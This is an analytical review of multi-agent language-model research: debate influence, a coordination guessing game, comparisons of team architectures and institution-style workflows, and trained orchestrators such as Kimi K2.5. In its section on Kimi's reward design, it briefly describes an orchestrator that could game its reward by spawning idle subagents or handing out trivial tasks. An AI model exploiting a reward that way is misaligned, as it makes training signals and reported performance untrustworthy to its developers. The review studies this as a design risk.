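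In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) argue that a team can beat a single agent through discussion if its more competent members have more influence. But agents can't observe competence directly, so influence depends on things like how confident an agent seems and how many others agreed with it from the start.

An agent's confidence is a poor substitute for known expertise. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested votes weighted by how confident the agents said they were. The results were almost identical to those of an ordinary vote, because one of the models gave nearly every answer a confidence of at least 85 out of 100.

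A record of past performance may work better. Batra and colleagues showed a model another agent's argument and varied how they described that agent. Changing the described record from poor to strong influenced the model more than changing the described status from ordinary member of the public to professor. A professor with a poor record had less influence than an agent with no description. However, the moon teams knew that their expert had the most accurate ranking, and they still compromised.

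A program can also estimate the agents' reliability and weight their answers itself. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) presents a method that does this without an answer key and accounts for similar agents agreeing because they make the same mistakes. On 160 general-knowledge questions, its ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.94 with their true accuracy, while three simpler methods ranked a group of weak agents first. The new method could not produce a stable ranking on two other sets of questions.

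Pappu and colleagues searched automatically for better instructions. On the moon task, the winning prompt told agents that the safest strategy was to copy the expert's ranking exactly. This reduced the average error from 23.2 to 16.8, closing two-thirds of the gap to the expert's solo error of 13.6. The improvement came from a rule that put one agent in charge, and the remaining gap shows that the agents didn't follow it completely. Pappu and colleagues conclude that today's teams will probably need explicit roles and workflows.

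### A game in which agreement fails

In those tasks, agents could succeed by copying the right colleague. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, which Christoph Riedl first posted in October 2025, uses a game that agents usually can't win by all doing the same thing. Ten agents each guess a number from 0 to 50, and their guesses must add up to a hidden target. They can't communicate, and they don't know one another's guesses or how many agents there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

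Suppose the target sum is 125 and all ten agents search by halving the remaining range. They all guess 25, then 12, then 18, and so on. When they all guess 12, the sum is 120, which is too low, and when they all guess 13, it is 130, which is too high. If they keep moving together, they can alternate between the two forever. They would win if five guessed 12 and five guessed 13, but no agent can tell from the feedback which group to join.

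Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the *plain* condition, agents received the rules and advice to search by halving the range. In the *persona* condition, each agent also received a short biography, such as that of a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. In the third condition, agents had personas and were told to consider what the others might guess and adjust their own guess to complement the group. The first two prompts encouraged all agents to behave alike, while the third was close to an instruction to divide roles.

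### What synergy means and how to measure it

*Synergy* is information that several things provide together and none provides alone. In a simpler game, two agents might each guess high or low at random, and win if exactly one of them guesses high. If we know only one agent's guess, the chance of a win is still 50%, but if we know both guesses, we know the result. The opposite is *redundancy*, where each agent provides the same information, as when two agents always make the same guess.

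Riedl measured this with *mutual information*, written I(A; B), which is the amount by which knowing A reduces our uncertainty about B. In the two-agent game, each guess alone has 0 bits of information about the result and the pair has 1 bit, so the synergy is 1 bit. One of Riedl's tests applies the idea to the whole group:

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(X now; V next)

V is the amount by which the group's sum missed the target, X is one agent's guess, and the summation runs over all ten agents. If S is positive, the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do when we add up their contributions. When several agents share the same information, the test subtracts it once for each of them, so it can miss synergy.

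A second test measures, for every pair of agents, how much information about their next guesses can be found only by combining their current ones. A third measures how well three agents' guesses predict the group's next error, which indicates whether their behaviour is linked to the shared goal.

Patterns like these can also arise by chance, so Riedl compared the real games with shuffled copies. Each game can be written as a table with a row for each round and a column for each agent. Shuffling within the rows swaps guesses between agents in the same round. The group's sum stays the same, but if one agent had always guessed high to balance another, that pattern disappears. Shuffling within the columns moves each agent's guesses to different rounds, which disrupts how agents adjusted to one another over time. If the real game scores higher than nearly all its shuffled copies, its patterns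 are unlikely to be due to chance.

Ten agents that receive the same feedback will move together even without coordinating. Riedl therefore also compared them with simulated agents that halved the range and ignored each other.

### Which groups coordinated

With GPT-4.1, all three conditions showed signs of synergy, but the evidence was uneven. In the whole-group test, only 3.5% of games were significant on their own, less than the 5% or so expected by chance. A combined test over all the games was highly significant, so some games may have had an effect, but we can't assume that a typical group did. In the test of pairs, 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of groups told to think about others showed significant synergy.

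In the test of three agents, their guesses helped predict the group's next error only in the third condition, where agents were told to think about others. Groups in this condition were also the only ones to show more synergy than the simulated agents in a stricter version of the pair test. When that version used a different correction for trends over time, however, only groups in the other two conditions did. The instruction changed how the agents coordinated, but the amount of synergy measured depends on the method of analysis.

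It did not significantly change how often GPT-4.1 groups won. Riedl found that neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both early in the game were more likely to win. This makes sense because the game requires agents to pursue the same total while making different guesses.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition. The table gives the share of groups that won and, in brackets, the share in which agents differed measurably in how they guessed.

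| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% (86%) | 14% (92%) | 5.5% (80%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% (68%) | 59% (77%) | 61% (86%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% (64%) | 75% (77%) | 71% (86%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% (89%) | 71% (94%) | 58% (97%) |

The smallest model nearly always produced groups whose members differed, and those groups nearly always lost. Losing may explain some of the measured differences, because losing games last longer and so give more data in which to detect them. But the result shows that a group can have distinct members without a useful division of labour, just as invented role names can vary without real specialisation.

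Thinking about others could also hinder agents. Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in endless loops when the feedback seemed contradictory, for example when 8 was too low and 9 too high. Some recognised that the others' guesses might have changed but could not settle on a response. Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they had reconsidered more than once.

### How much a few lines of instruction changed

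Free discussion mostly produced agreement. In Batra and colleagues' debates, 94% to 99% of the groups that started divided were unanimous by the twelfth round. Agents differed more in the guessing game, partly because they had no answers from other agents to copy. The debating agents also needed to defer to the right member, and the agents in the guessing game also needed to complement one another.

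Giving agents personas raised the success rate of all four additional models, by 20 points for Qwen3. Also instructing them to think about others added no consistent benefit. Riedl found no evidence that the choice or diversity of personas mattered. Personas may have helped simply by making identical agents behave differently. In preliminary tests, GPT-4.1 groups also won more often at a higher *temperature*, which makes a model's choices more random. Giving each agent a random number might therefore work as well as a persona, but Riedl did not test this.

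A designer who understood the game could do better than either. If nine agents always guessed 12 and the tenth searched by halving the range, the tenth would soon reach 17 and the group would hit 125. The agents would not need to model one another, because only one would be changing its guess. Riedl did not include a group with assigned roles of this kind, or claim that ten agents did better than one. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt can change how agents coordinate, but not whether coordination they work out themselves is better than assigned roles.

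## Designed structures compared across tasks and models

A designer could solve Riedl's guessing game by keeping nine agents still and letting one search, but that structure would be useless for most other work. Designers therefore need to know how much the choice of structure matters, and whether a structure that suits one task or model also suits others. Three studies have compared many designed structures on the same tasks, and they report large differences. In one study, teams did between 81% better and 70% worse than a single agent. The differences between kinds of task are convincing, but several of the others shrink or disappear when we examine how the researchers measured them.

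### One agent against four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which Yubin Kim and colleagues first posted in December 2025 and later extended, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an *independent* team, the agents work without contact and the system joins their outputs. In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In a *decentralised* team, the agents debate until they agree. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also exchange some messages.

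The researchers tested these on six benchmarks with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 260 configurations. For teams, the table shows the percentage change from the single agent's score, so +80.8% on financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
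| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The average effect of using a team was −0.3%, so the task mattered far more than whether one agent or several worked on it.

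The agents' records suggest that the difference depends on whether a task can be divided into useful parts. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary. In financial analysis, by contrast, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator then combined their useful findings.

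This fits Thompson's distinction between pooled and sequential work, but the study is a weak test of it. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score based partly on how much worse teams had done on it, so the score can't independently explain why teams did worse. Financial analysis and Minecraft also have almost the same score, 0.407 and 0.419, but opposite results. A better test would have people judge how easily each task divides before any team attempts it.

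The teams and single agents may also have had unequal computation, although the researchers intended it to be equal. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while a centralised team's workers could take up to 45 in total (three agents, with three steps each in up to five rounds). Both solved about 46% of tasks on average, but single agents had about three times as many successes per token, so the centralised teams must have used about three times as many tokens. Extra computation may therefore explain part of the gain in financial analysis. It can't explain the loss in Minecraft, so that result is more convincing.

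### What error amplification measures

Kim and colleagues report an *error amplification* of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised ones, with a single agent counting as 1. The 17.2 cannot mean that independent teams failed 17 times as many tasks, because single agents already failed about 53% of them.

The figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the agents' records. The paper has a separate measure for failed tasks:

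A = E_team / E_single

Here E is the share of tasks that ended in failure. On average, single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, independent teams 63.0% and centralised teams 53.7%. A is therefore about 1.18 (0.630/0.534) for independent teams and about 1.01 for centralised teams. Independent teams failed only 18% more often than single agents, and teams with a central checker avoided nearly all of that increase.

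An orchestrator can help as a checker because it sees every agent's work. If two agents report different revenue for the same company, the orchestrator may notice, while an independent team puts both figures in its answer. In the study, centralised teams omitted relevant context at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 24.1% for independent teams.

The independent teams were also an unusually weak form of teamwork, because the system that combined their outputs was not allowed to compare them or take a vote. A majority vote might have caught some of the errors that the orchestrator caught, with much less computation. The comparison therefore shows that checking helps, but not that the checker has to be an agent in charge of the others.

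### When a single agent is good enough

Kim and colleagues concluded that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible because a strong agent leaves fewer mistakes for others to correct, while coordination still takes effort. In software repair, a centralised team raised GPT-5 nano's score from 5% to 35% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 70% to 50%, though each figure comes from only 20 tasks.

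The threshold comes from an equation that predicts a configuration's score. In it, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is how far the single agent's score is above average, in standard deviations. The effect reaches zero when P = 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a score of about 45%.

The threshold is much less certain than this suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second coefficient were exactly right, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below average to 0.66 above. The results also include exceptions. Decentralised teams improved on single agents that already scored 62.9% on office tasks, while three of the four kinds of team did worse than single agents that scored only 34.4% on command-line tasks.

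The 260 configurations also come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark tend to be similar. When the researchers allowed for this, the second coefficient was no longer statistically significant (p rose from 0.004 to 0.105). They still call the threshold their most robust finding, mainly because another term in the equation, the single agent's score, remained significant. But that term's coefficient is positive, which shows that teams do well on the tasks that single agents do well on. It doesn't show that teams lose their advantage on those tasks.

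If such a threshold exists, even approximately, more tasks will move above it as new models appear. The coding tests by Lyu and colleagues, in which a newer model gained much less from subagents, fit this pattern.

### Predicting the best architecture

Kim and colleagues also meant the equation to help engineers choose a structure without trying them all. They tested it by *cross-validation*, in which they split the configurations into five parts, fitted the equation to four and predicted the scores in the fifth. They measured its accuracy with R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. R² is about 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect predictions.

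The cross-validated R² was 0.373, down from 0.513 in the first version of the study, which had four benchmarks. Information about how the teams coordinated contributed very little. An equation with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. Adding the single agent's score, all the coordination measures and their interactions raised this by 0.013, far less than the standard deviation of 0.170 between the five parts. The gain may be small because each architecture has one fixed value for each coordination measure, such as 285% extra tokens for centralised teams, so the equation cannot reflect that a team may coordinate well in financial analysis and badly in Minecraft.

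The equation did better at choosing an architecture, picking the best one for 87% of unseen configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. It can do this without predicting scores accurately if it ranks the architectures correctly. But the unseen configurations came from the same six benchmarks, so the equation had already used other models' results on those tasks. Google's post about the study calls the configurations unseen tasks, which makes the result sound more general than it is.

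The researchers also tested three newer models on web research. The equation ranked the hybrid team first for all three and predicted a score of 56%. The hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%, and another architecture did better each time. An engineer could reasonably use the equation as a rough guide for familiar tasks and models, but would need to test its predictions before relying on them for a new task or model.

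In centralised teams doing web research, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did slightly better than weak workers under a strong one, by 2 to 5 points with each of OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's models. Cursor used the opposite arrangement to rebuild SQLite and saved money with a strong planner and cheap workers. The results may differ because Cursor's planners did most of the difficult design work, whereas in web research the workers have to find the answer.

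### Political institutions as workflows

A designer can also borrow a structure from human government. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) turns seven historical institutions into workflows for language models. The commanderies of Qin and Han China, the Mongol Empire and the Soviet party-state become plain *pipelines*, in which each stage passes its work to the next. The workflows based on Tang China and the United States add *gates*, which are stages that can reject work. In the Edo Japan workflow, four agents work in parallel on separate parts, and in the Athens workflow, seven citizens vote on a proposal.

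Each workflow and a single agent attempted the 23 tasks in PinchBench, which involve using tools for work such as managing a calendar or drafting an email.

| Average score (%) | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Qin and Han | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
| Soviet | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 |
| Mongol | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
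| United States | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| Edo | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Athens | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

A different institution scored highest with each model. The Tang workflow was the best with MiniMax and the worst with Gemini, where a single agent would have scored more than twice as much.

In the Tang workflow, an agent representing the Zhongshu department drafts a plan, and a second agent, the Menxia, reviews it. If the Menxia approves, six "ministries" carry out the work in parallel. If it rejects the plan, the Zhongshu must revise and resubmit it. This works well if the reviewer can spot a bad plan and the planner can fix it. With MiniMax, tasks took an average of 5.9 steps and none scored zero.

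With Kimi, the two agents often got stuck in what Fei and colleagues call a *gate loop*. The Menxia rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks reached the 32-step limit without any approval. The average task used 89,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 for a single agent that scored practically the same. Their software has an optional guard that forces approval after a set number of rejections, but it was evidently off or set too high. The guard would reduce the wasted tokens, but the ministries would then have to work from a plan the reviewer had rejected.

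With Gemini, 15 of the 23 tasks scored zero. Gate loops can't explain this, because tasks took only 5.6 steps on average, slightly fewer than with MiniMax. The gate may have approved bad plans, or the ministries may have carried out good plans badly, but the published figures don't show which.

The United States workflow avoids loops because a rejection ends the task, but a plan must pass five gates. If each gate approved 90% of the plans it received, only 59% would pass all five (0.9⁵). Fei and colleagues propose *gate density*, the share of stages that are gates, to predict such problems. It is 1/6 for Tang and 5/9 for the United States. Two examples are too few to show that gate density predicts these problems, especially when a rejection has such different consequences in each.

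### How much of this is structure?

Fei and colleagues conclude that a team's structure is one of the main influences on its performance, because the best and worst institutions scored 57 to 61 points apart, depending on the model. The Soviet and Mongol workflows are a reason to doubt this. Both are plain pipelines without gates, with six and seven stages respectively. With Kimi, the Soviet workflow had the worst score (8.7%) and the Mongol workflow had the best (67.3%), so the whole gap for that model is between two teams of the same basic shape.

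Something else must have caused most of that difference. The institutions also differed in their role instructions and number of agents, which ranged from five to ten, and each model attempted each workflow only once. Kimi may also have had trouble with the tools in PinchBench, since it was the weakest of the three models there but the strongest on ClaweBench, a second set of 104 longer tasks.

The amount of computation varied too. With MiniMax, a single agent used 9,000 tokens per task and the Qin and Han pipeline used 81,000, so the pipeline's much higher score is not a fair measure of what organisation added. With Gemini, the two used nearly the same number of tokens, and the pipeline led by only 1.5 points. The Edo workflow is the best evidence that structure has an effect, since with Gemini it scored 24 points more than the single agent and used fewer tokens.

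The gap between the best and worst institutions was much smaller on ClaweBench, at 8 to 12 points, and the ranking was more stable than Fei and colleagues suggest. The three plain pipelines beat the single agent with every model, and the Qin and Han pipeline came first with two models and second with the third. That pipeline also beat the single agent with every model on PinchBench. A designer who knew nothing about the model would have done well to choose it over the more elaborate institutions.

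Companies are another possible template. *OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared a hierarchy of executives, workers and compliance staff with a flat team with many of the same roles. The hierarchy scored higher in seven of nine combinations of model and test, and used 46% to 79% fewer tokens in all nine. On unanswerable questions, the hierarchy declined to answer between 14% and 40% of the time, depending on the model and settings, while flat teams almost never declined and single agents never did.

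In the laptop experiment, by contrast, the hierarchical team used more tokens. The results differ mainly because the teams in the two studies had little in common beyond their labels. In Wang and colleagues' study, the executives could assign an easy question to a single worker, while everyone in the flat team joined a shared discussion. In the laptop experiment, the hierarchical team did the same work as the flat team and then added revisions. Whether a hierarchy saves tokens therefore depends on whether the agents at the top use their authority to reduce the work or add to it.

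### A setting between central control and delegation

In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) built one adjustable system rather than comparing separate designs. A setting, *d*, which runs from 0 to 1, controls how the system divides work between two branches that share the same five agents.

In the centralised branch, a manager makes a plan, picks a worker for each step, reviews the result and can order the worker to redo it. The decentralised branch is AgentNet, which another group published in 2025. The agent that currently holds a piece of work can do it, split it or forward it to another agent. It chooses based on its past experience, the other agents' listed skills and the strength of its links to them. Links strengthen or weaken depending on how earlier hand-offs went, and agents stop considering the weakest ones.

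All five agents use the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B. At first, the "mathematical" agent differs from the others only in its skill figures, which are 1.0 for mathematics and 0.6 for everything else. These figures make other agents more likely to send it mathematical work, but don't make it better at mathematics.

At *d* = 0 the whole task goes to the centralised branch, and at *d* = 1 the whole task goes to AgentNet. For any setting in between, a coordinator first splits the task. It makes small steps if *d* is at most 0.5 and larger subtasks if *d* is above 0.5. Each piece then has a probability *q* of going to AgentNet:

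q = 2d, if 0 < d ≤ 0.5

q = 2d − 1, if 0.5 < d < 1

Suppose *d* = 0.2 and the coordinator splits a mathematics problem into ten small subtasks. Since *q* = 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, about four subtasks go to AgentNet and six to the manager. At *d* = 0.7, *q* is again 0.4, but the coordinator might make only three larger subtasks. The system chooses the branch for each subtask at random, regardless of which branch would handle it better.

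A small change in *d* can therefore shift the allocation abruptly. At *d* = 0.5, every piece goes to AgentNet, but at 0.5001, the pieces are larger and almost all of them go to the manager.

### Did intermediate settings do better?

Peng and colleagues tested both ends and thirteen intermediate settings on five sets of questions. They ran the MMLU-Pro set twice, once after the agents had practised on a different set, BBH, and once after practice on other MMLU-Pro questions. In five of the six cases, an intermediate setting had the highest average score.

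| Correct answers (%) | *d* = 0 | Average of 13 intermediate settings | Best intermediate setting | *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 21.7 | 82.4 | 88.7 | 95.3 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 61.9 | 60.9 | 66.7 | 48.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, practice on BBH | 66.2 | 83.5 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, practice on MMLU-Pro | 70.5 | 81.7 | 84.8 | 64.3 |
| RBench-T | 55.8 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 55.4 |
| SMFR | 24.3 | 37.5 | 41.1 | 4.2 |

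The fact that an intermediate setting came first in five of the six cases is almost no evidence that intermediate settings are better, because thirteen of the fifteen settings are intermediate. If all fifteen were equally good and only luck separated them, an intermediate setting would come first in 5.2 of the six cases on average, and in at least five about 81% of the time. The average intermediate setting, which isn't picked for having won, beat both ends in only three cases.

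Luck could have affected these results a lot, because each setting had only three runs, or two for agents that had practised on MMLU-Pro. Those agents scored 46% and 82% in their two runs at *d* = 1. On AIME, the best intermediate setting beat *d* = 0 by about four questions out of 90.

Some gaps in the table are far too large to be luck, but they probably have little to do with mixing the two branches. The system doesn't split the task at either end of the range of *d*, but it does at *d* = 0.0001, while still sending almost everything to the manager. That change alone raised the score from 21.7% to 75.0% on BBH, from 66.2% to 82.4% on MMLU-Pro after practice on BBH, and from 24.3% to 41.1% on SMFR. Only the AIME score fell, and the drop was slight. Splitting the task may have helped, or the coordinator may have been better at formatting the final answer as required.

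Comparing only settings with pieces of the same size is a fairer test of mixing. With small steps, almost nothing goes to AgentNet at *d* = 0.0001 and everything does at *d* = 0.5. With larger subtasks, *d* = 0.5001 and *d* = 0.9999 are close to the same two extremes. Two sizes and six cases give twelve comparisons, and the best mixture beat both extremes in five of them. It led by about one point in four of those and three points in the fifth, even though it was the best of four or five mixtures each time. So there is no good evidence that mixing helped.

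Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't show that mixing caused the gains. The best setting for MMLU-Pro after practice on BBH was *d* = 0.5, which uses only AgentNet, and the best for SMFR was *d* = 0.0001, which is almost entirely centralised. The experiment does show that neither branch is always better. AgentNet did better than the manager on BBH with either size of piece, perhaps because its agents had practised on similar questions, but it did worse on SMFR with both sizes.

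### What a better choice would be worth

If the best structure varies, a team loses some performance by using the same one for everything. We can estimate how much from the published scores by comparing the best single structure with the best structure for each case.

| | Best single choice for every case | Best choice for each case | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, six benchmarks | Decentralised, 46% | 51% | 5 |
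| Fei and colleagues, PinchBench, three models | Edo, 61% | 81% | 20 |
| Fei and colleagues, ClaweBench, three models | Qin and Han, 43.4% | 43.6% | 0.2 |
| Peng and colleagues, six cases | *d* = 0.75, 71% | 74% | 4 |

These differences are upper limits, because the ideal chooser knows the results in advance and benefits from lucky runs. The largest comes from PinchBench, where each score rests on one attempt at 23 tasks. On the other tests, a sensible fixed choice would have scored within about five points of the best possible choice. Avoiding the worst structures may matter more than finding the best one, because a badly chosen structure can still do much worse, as the teams in Minecraft show.

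The three studies don't show whether agents would choose a good structure for themselves, because a designer wrote every option. Kim's decentralised agents could debate an answer, but they couldn't decide to appoint an orchestrator or leave a Minecraft task to one agent. The studies also leave out mixed arrangements like Dochkina's Sequential protocol.

AgentNet comes closest to an exception, because its agents decide who receives each piece of work and their links depend on their own history. That history seems to affect how work is divided. Peng and colleagues compared how the two branches divided MMLU-Pro work among the five agents, scoring the difference from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was 0.583 after practice on BBH and 0.015 after practice on MMLU-Pro, a much larger change than any they found from adjusting *d*. But before each test the researchers froze what the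 agents had learned, and neither the agents nor the manager could change *d*.

Fei and colleagues suggest adding a layer that would switch institutions during a task in response to signs such as repeated rejections, but they have not built one. With Kimi, such a layer could have ended the Tang workflow's loops after the first few rejections. On ClaweBench, choosing the best institution for each model would have gained only a fifth of a point over using the Qin and Han pipeline for every model. The layer would therefore have been worthwhile only if it added almost no overhead or could also match institutions to individual tasks.

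## Structure found by search or training

The switching layer that Fei and colleagues proposed would need a rule for choosing the institution that suits a task. A designer could write that rule by hand, but search or training could also produce it, or even produce the structure itself.

An optimiser can search for a good team structure before work starts. Alternatively, a company can train an orchestrator to build a new team for each task, or train every agent to follow the same rule for dealing with its neighbours and accept whatever organisation results. Agents have more influence over the structure under a shared rule than under an optimiser, but the result is harder for people to inspect.

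### Rewriting a team's instructions

*Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of search. Language models controlled three helpers in a simulated home. To prepare afternoon tea, the helpers had to find things like juice, wine and a pudding in different rooms and carry them to the coffee table. Without instructions about organisation, they repeated one another's messages and gave conflicting orders.

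Adding a sentence that named one agent as leader cut the average time from 103 steps to 93 with GPT-3.5 and from 58 to 55 with GPT-4. These gains of 5% to 10% are well below the "up to 30%" in the paper's introduction. Only the GPT-3.5 result was statistically significant, and only on a one-sided test, which checks for improvement but not for harm.

GPT-4 teams that elected a new leader about every nine steps finished in 49 steps, but used 2.5 times as many message tokens per step as teams with a fixed leader. Because the elected leaders also changed often, this result does not isolate the effect of elections. In most cases, Guo and colleagues could not tell whether the agents had good reasons for their votes.

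They then used two more language models to look for better structures. After each run, a Critic read everything the agents had said and done, listed each agent's mistakes and ranked them as leaders. A Coordinator read this assessment, along with figures for how much time and communication earlier runs had taken, and wrote a new instruction about who should lead and who should talk to whom. The team used the new instruction in its next run, and the cycle repeated. Corkill and Lesser had wanted a network to monitor and reorganise itself in a similar way, but here the Critic monitored the team from outside.

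The search produced a chain, a team with two leaders, and a team whose leadership could change during the task. The new structures sped up the GPT-3.5 team, though the result was again significant only on a one-sided test. The evidence of a speedup was weaker for the GPT-4 team (p = 0.06), and the gain for a team that mixed the two models could easily have been chance (p = 0.38). Performance fell when Guo and colleagues removed the Critic, because the Coordinator then had to process the full record itself and wrote vague instructions about flexible networks and rotating roles.

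The changing-leader structure came from the mixed team, where the search had shown no clear benefit. Guo and colleagues tried it on six new household tasks, and it was faster overall than a fixed leader (p < 0.05). It helped on the three long tasks and made little difference on the three short ones. Each structure had only two runs per task, so the result is encouraging but not strong evidence that the structure transfers to new tasks.

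The Critic and the Coordinator, which did no housework themselves, imposed these structures on the working agents, which had no say in the instruction they received. Guo and colleagues nonetheless describe the agents as forming the structures spontaneously.

### Generating the communication graph

Later systems search for a team's communication links directly instead of describing them in a sentence. G-Designer, from 2025, uses a neural network to design a communication graph for each task. ARG-Designer, a 2026 successor that Shiyuan Li and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference, also chooses the team's members. It generates the graph piece by piece, so each new piece can depend on earlier ones.

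*Waggle* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares G-Designer and ARG-Designer with its own system, using groups of 16, 32 and 64 agents. Some tasks took place on a grid, where agents had to catch a target or gather food. The others came from Silo-Bench, a set of language tasks in which each agent holds part of the information. ARG-Designer did better than G-Designer at every group size on both kinds of task, by about 5 or 6 percentage points on Silo-Bench.

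Its success rate there was still only about 20%, compared with about 11% for agents that could not communicate. Sixteen agents that exchanged messages over a sparse network succeeded 75% of the time. The graph designers kept their own ways of passing information and sent less than half as many messages, so this doesn't show that designed graphs are generally bad. But a graph made for a task can evidently be much worse than an ordinary network if it doesn't let enough information through.

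ARG-Designer's graph is imposed from outside the group, like any optimiser's design, whereas AgentNet's links change with the agents' own experience. ARG-Designer can adapt to a new task by generating another graph, but it must fit that graph to the task before any agent starts work.

### Training an orchestrator

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, gives this judgement to an agent that can revise it during the task. Its model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, can work alone or as the orchestrator of an "agent swarm". The Kimi Team trained the model by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earned high scores, called rewards (*Kimi K2.5*, 2026).

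Suppose a user wants the opening hours and ticket prices of 40 museums. The orchestrator might create eight subagents, give each a role and five museums, and combine their answers. It could also do all the work itself, or create more subagents after seeing the first results. The training tasks involved searching many sources, following several lines of reasoning, reading long documents or downloading many files. A single agent would struggle to finish them within its limits, but the prompts did not include instructions to divide the work.

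The Kimi Team trained only the orchestrator. The subagents ran on fixed earlier versions of the model, and training treated their answers as observations for the orchestrator, like search results. Training all the agents at once would have made it hard to decide which to reward, because the swarm may reach the right answer even if one subagent did poor work, or fail even if most did well. To save computation, the team started with small subagents and later switched to larger ones.

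The reward had three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf measures the quality of the final result, and the other two terms guard against opposite failures. An orchestrator may never learn to use subagents because doing everything itself is safer at first. The Kimi Team call this *serial collapse*, and r_parallel counters it by rewarding the orchestrator for creating subagents. That reward alone would encourage *spurious parallelism*, in which the orchestrator creates many subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards it when subagents complete their tasks. λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero over the course of training, leaving only r_perf.

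An orchestrator could still collect r_finish by handing out trivial tasks. The limit on time makes this less useful. Training and evaluation measure time in *critical steps*:

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

The sum runs over the stages of the task. If each of 40 museums takes four steps, a single agent needs 160. If eight subagents handle five museums each, every subagent takes 20 steps, and the orchestrator's one step brings the stage to 21. If one subagent gets 33 museums and the other seven get one each, the stage takes 133 steps. The orchestrator therefore has to divide the work evenly as well as use many subagents.

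However, the measure does not count duplicated work. If eight more subagents looked up the same museums, the stage would still take 21 critical steps but use about twice as much computation.

### What the swarm gained

| Score (%) | K2.5 alone | K2.5 swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

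On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and the speedup was largest at the highest score. The result on Moonshot's own test is the least surprising, because Moonshot designed that test to reward parallel work.

Most of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp may come from better memory management rather than teamwork. A single K2.5 agent that discarded its history when its memory filled up scored 74.9%, a gain of 14.3 points compared with the swarm's 17.8. Subagents also help keep memory from filling up, since each has its own and sends back only what the orchestrator needs. Lyu and colleagues found a similar benefit from fresh starts in coding.

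These results also don't isolate the effect of training, because they compare the swarm with single agents, not with an untrained orchestrator or a workflow that an engineer wrote for the same subagents. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training, which suggests that the orchestrator learned something useful, but the results don't show how much better it became than a sensible fixed plan. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, calls K2.5 the most openly documented industrial example of a trained orchestrator, yet concludes that outsiders could not reproduce it from the published details.

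Moonshot has since raised the maximum size of the swarm from 100 subagents in K2.5 to 300 in K2.6, released in April 2026, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*. The launch post for the next model, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), describes more than 20 subagents working at once to analyse 391 gravitational-wave events, but doesn't explain how the company trained the orchestrator. K3 scored 90.4% on BrowseComp, apparently as a single agent, with a million-token context window and without discarding any context. A swarm may still save time on such tasks, but it matters less for accuracy as models improve and their context windows grow.

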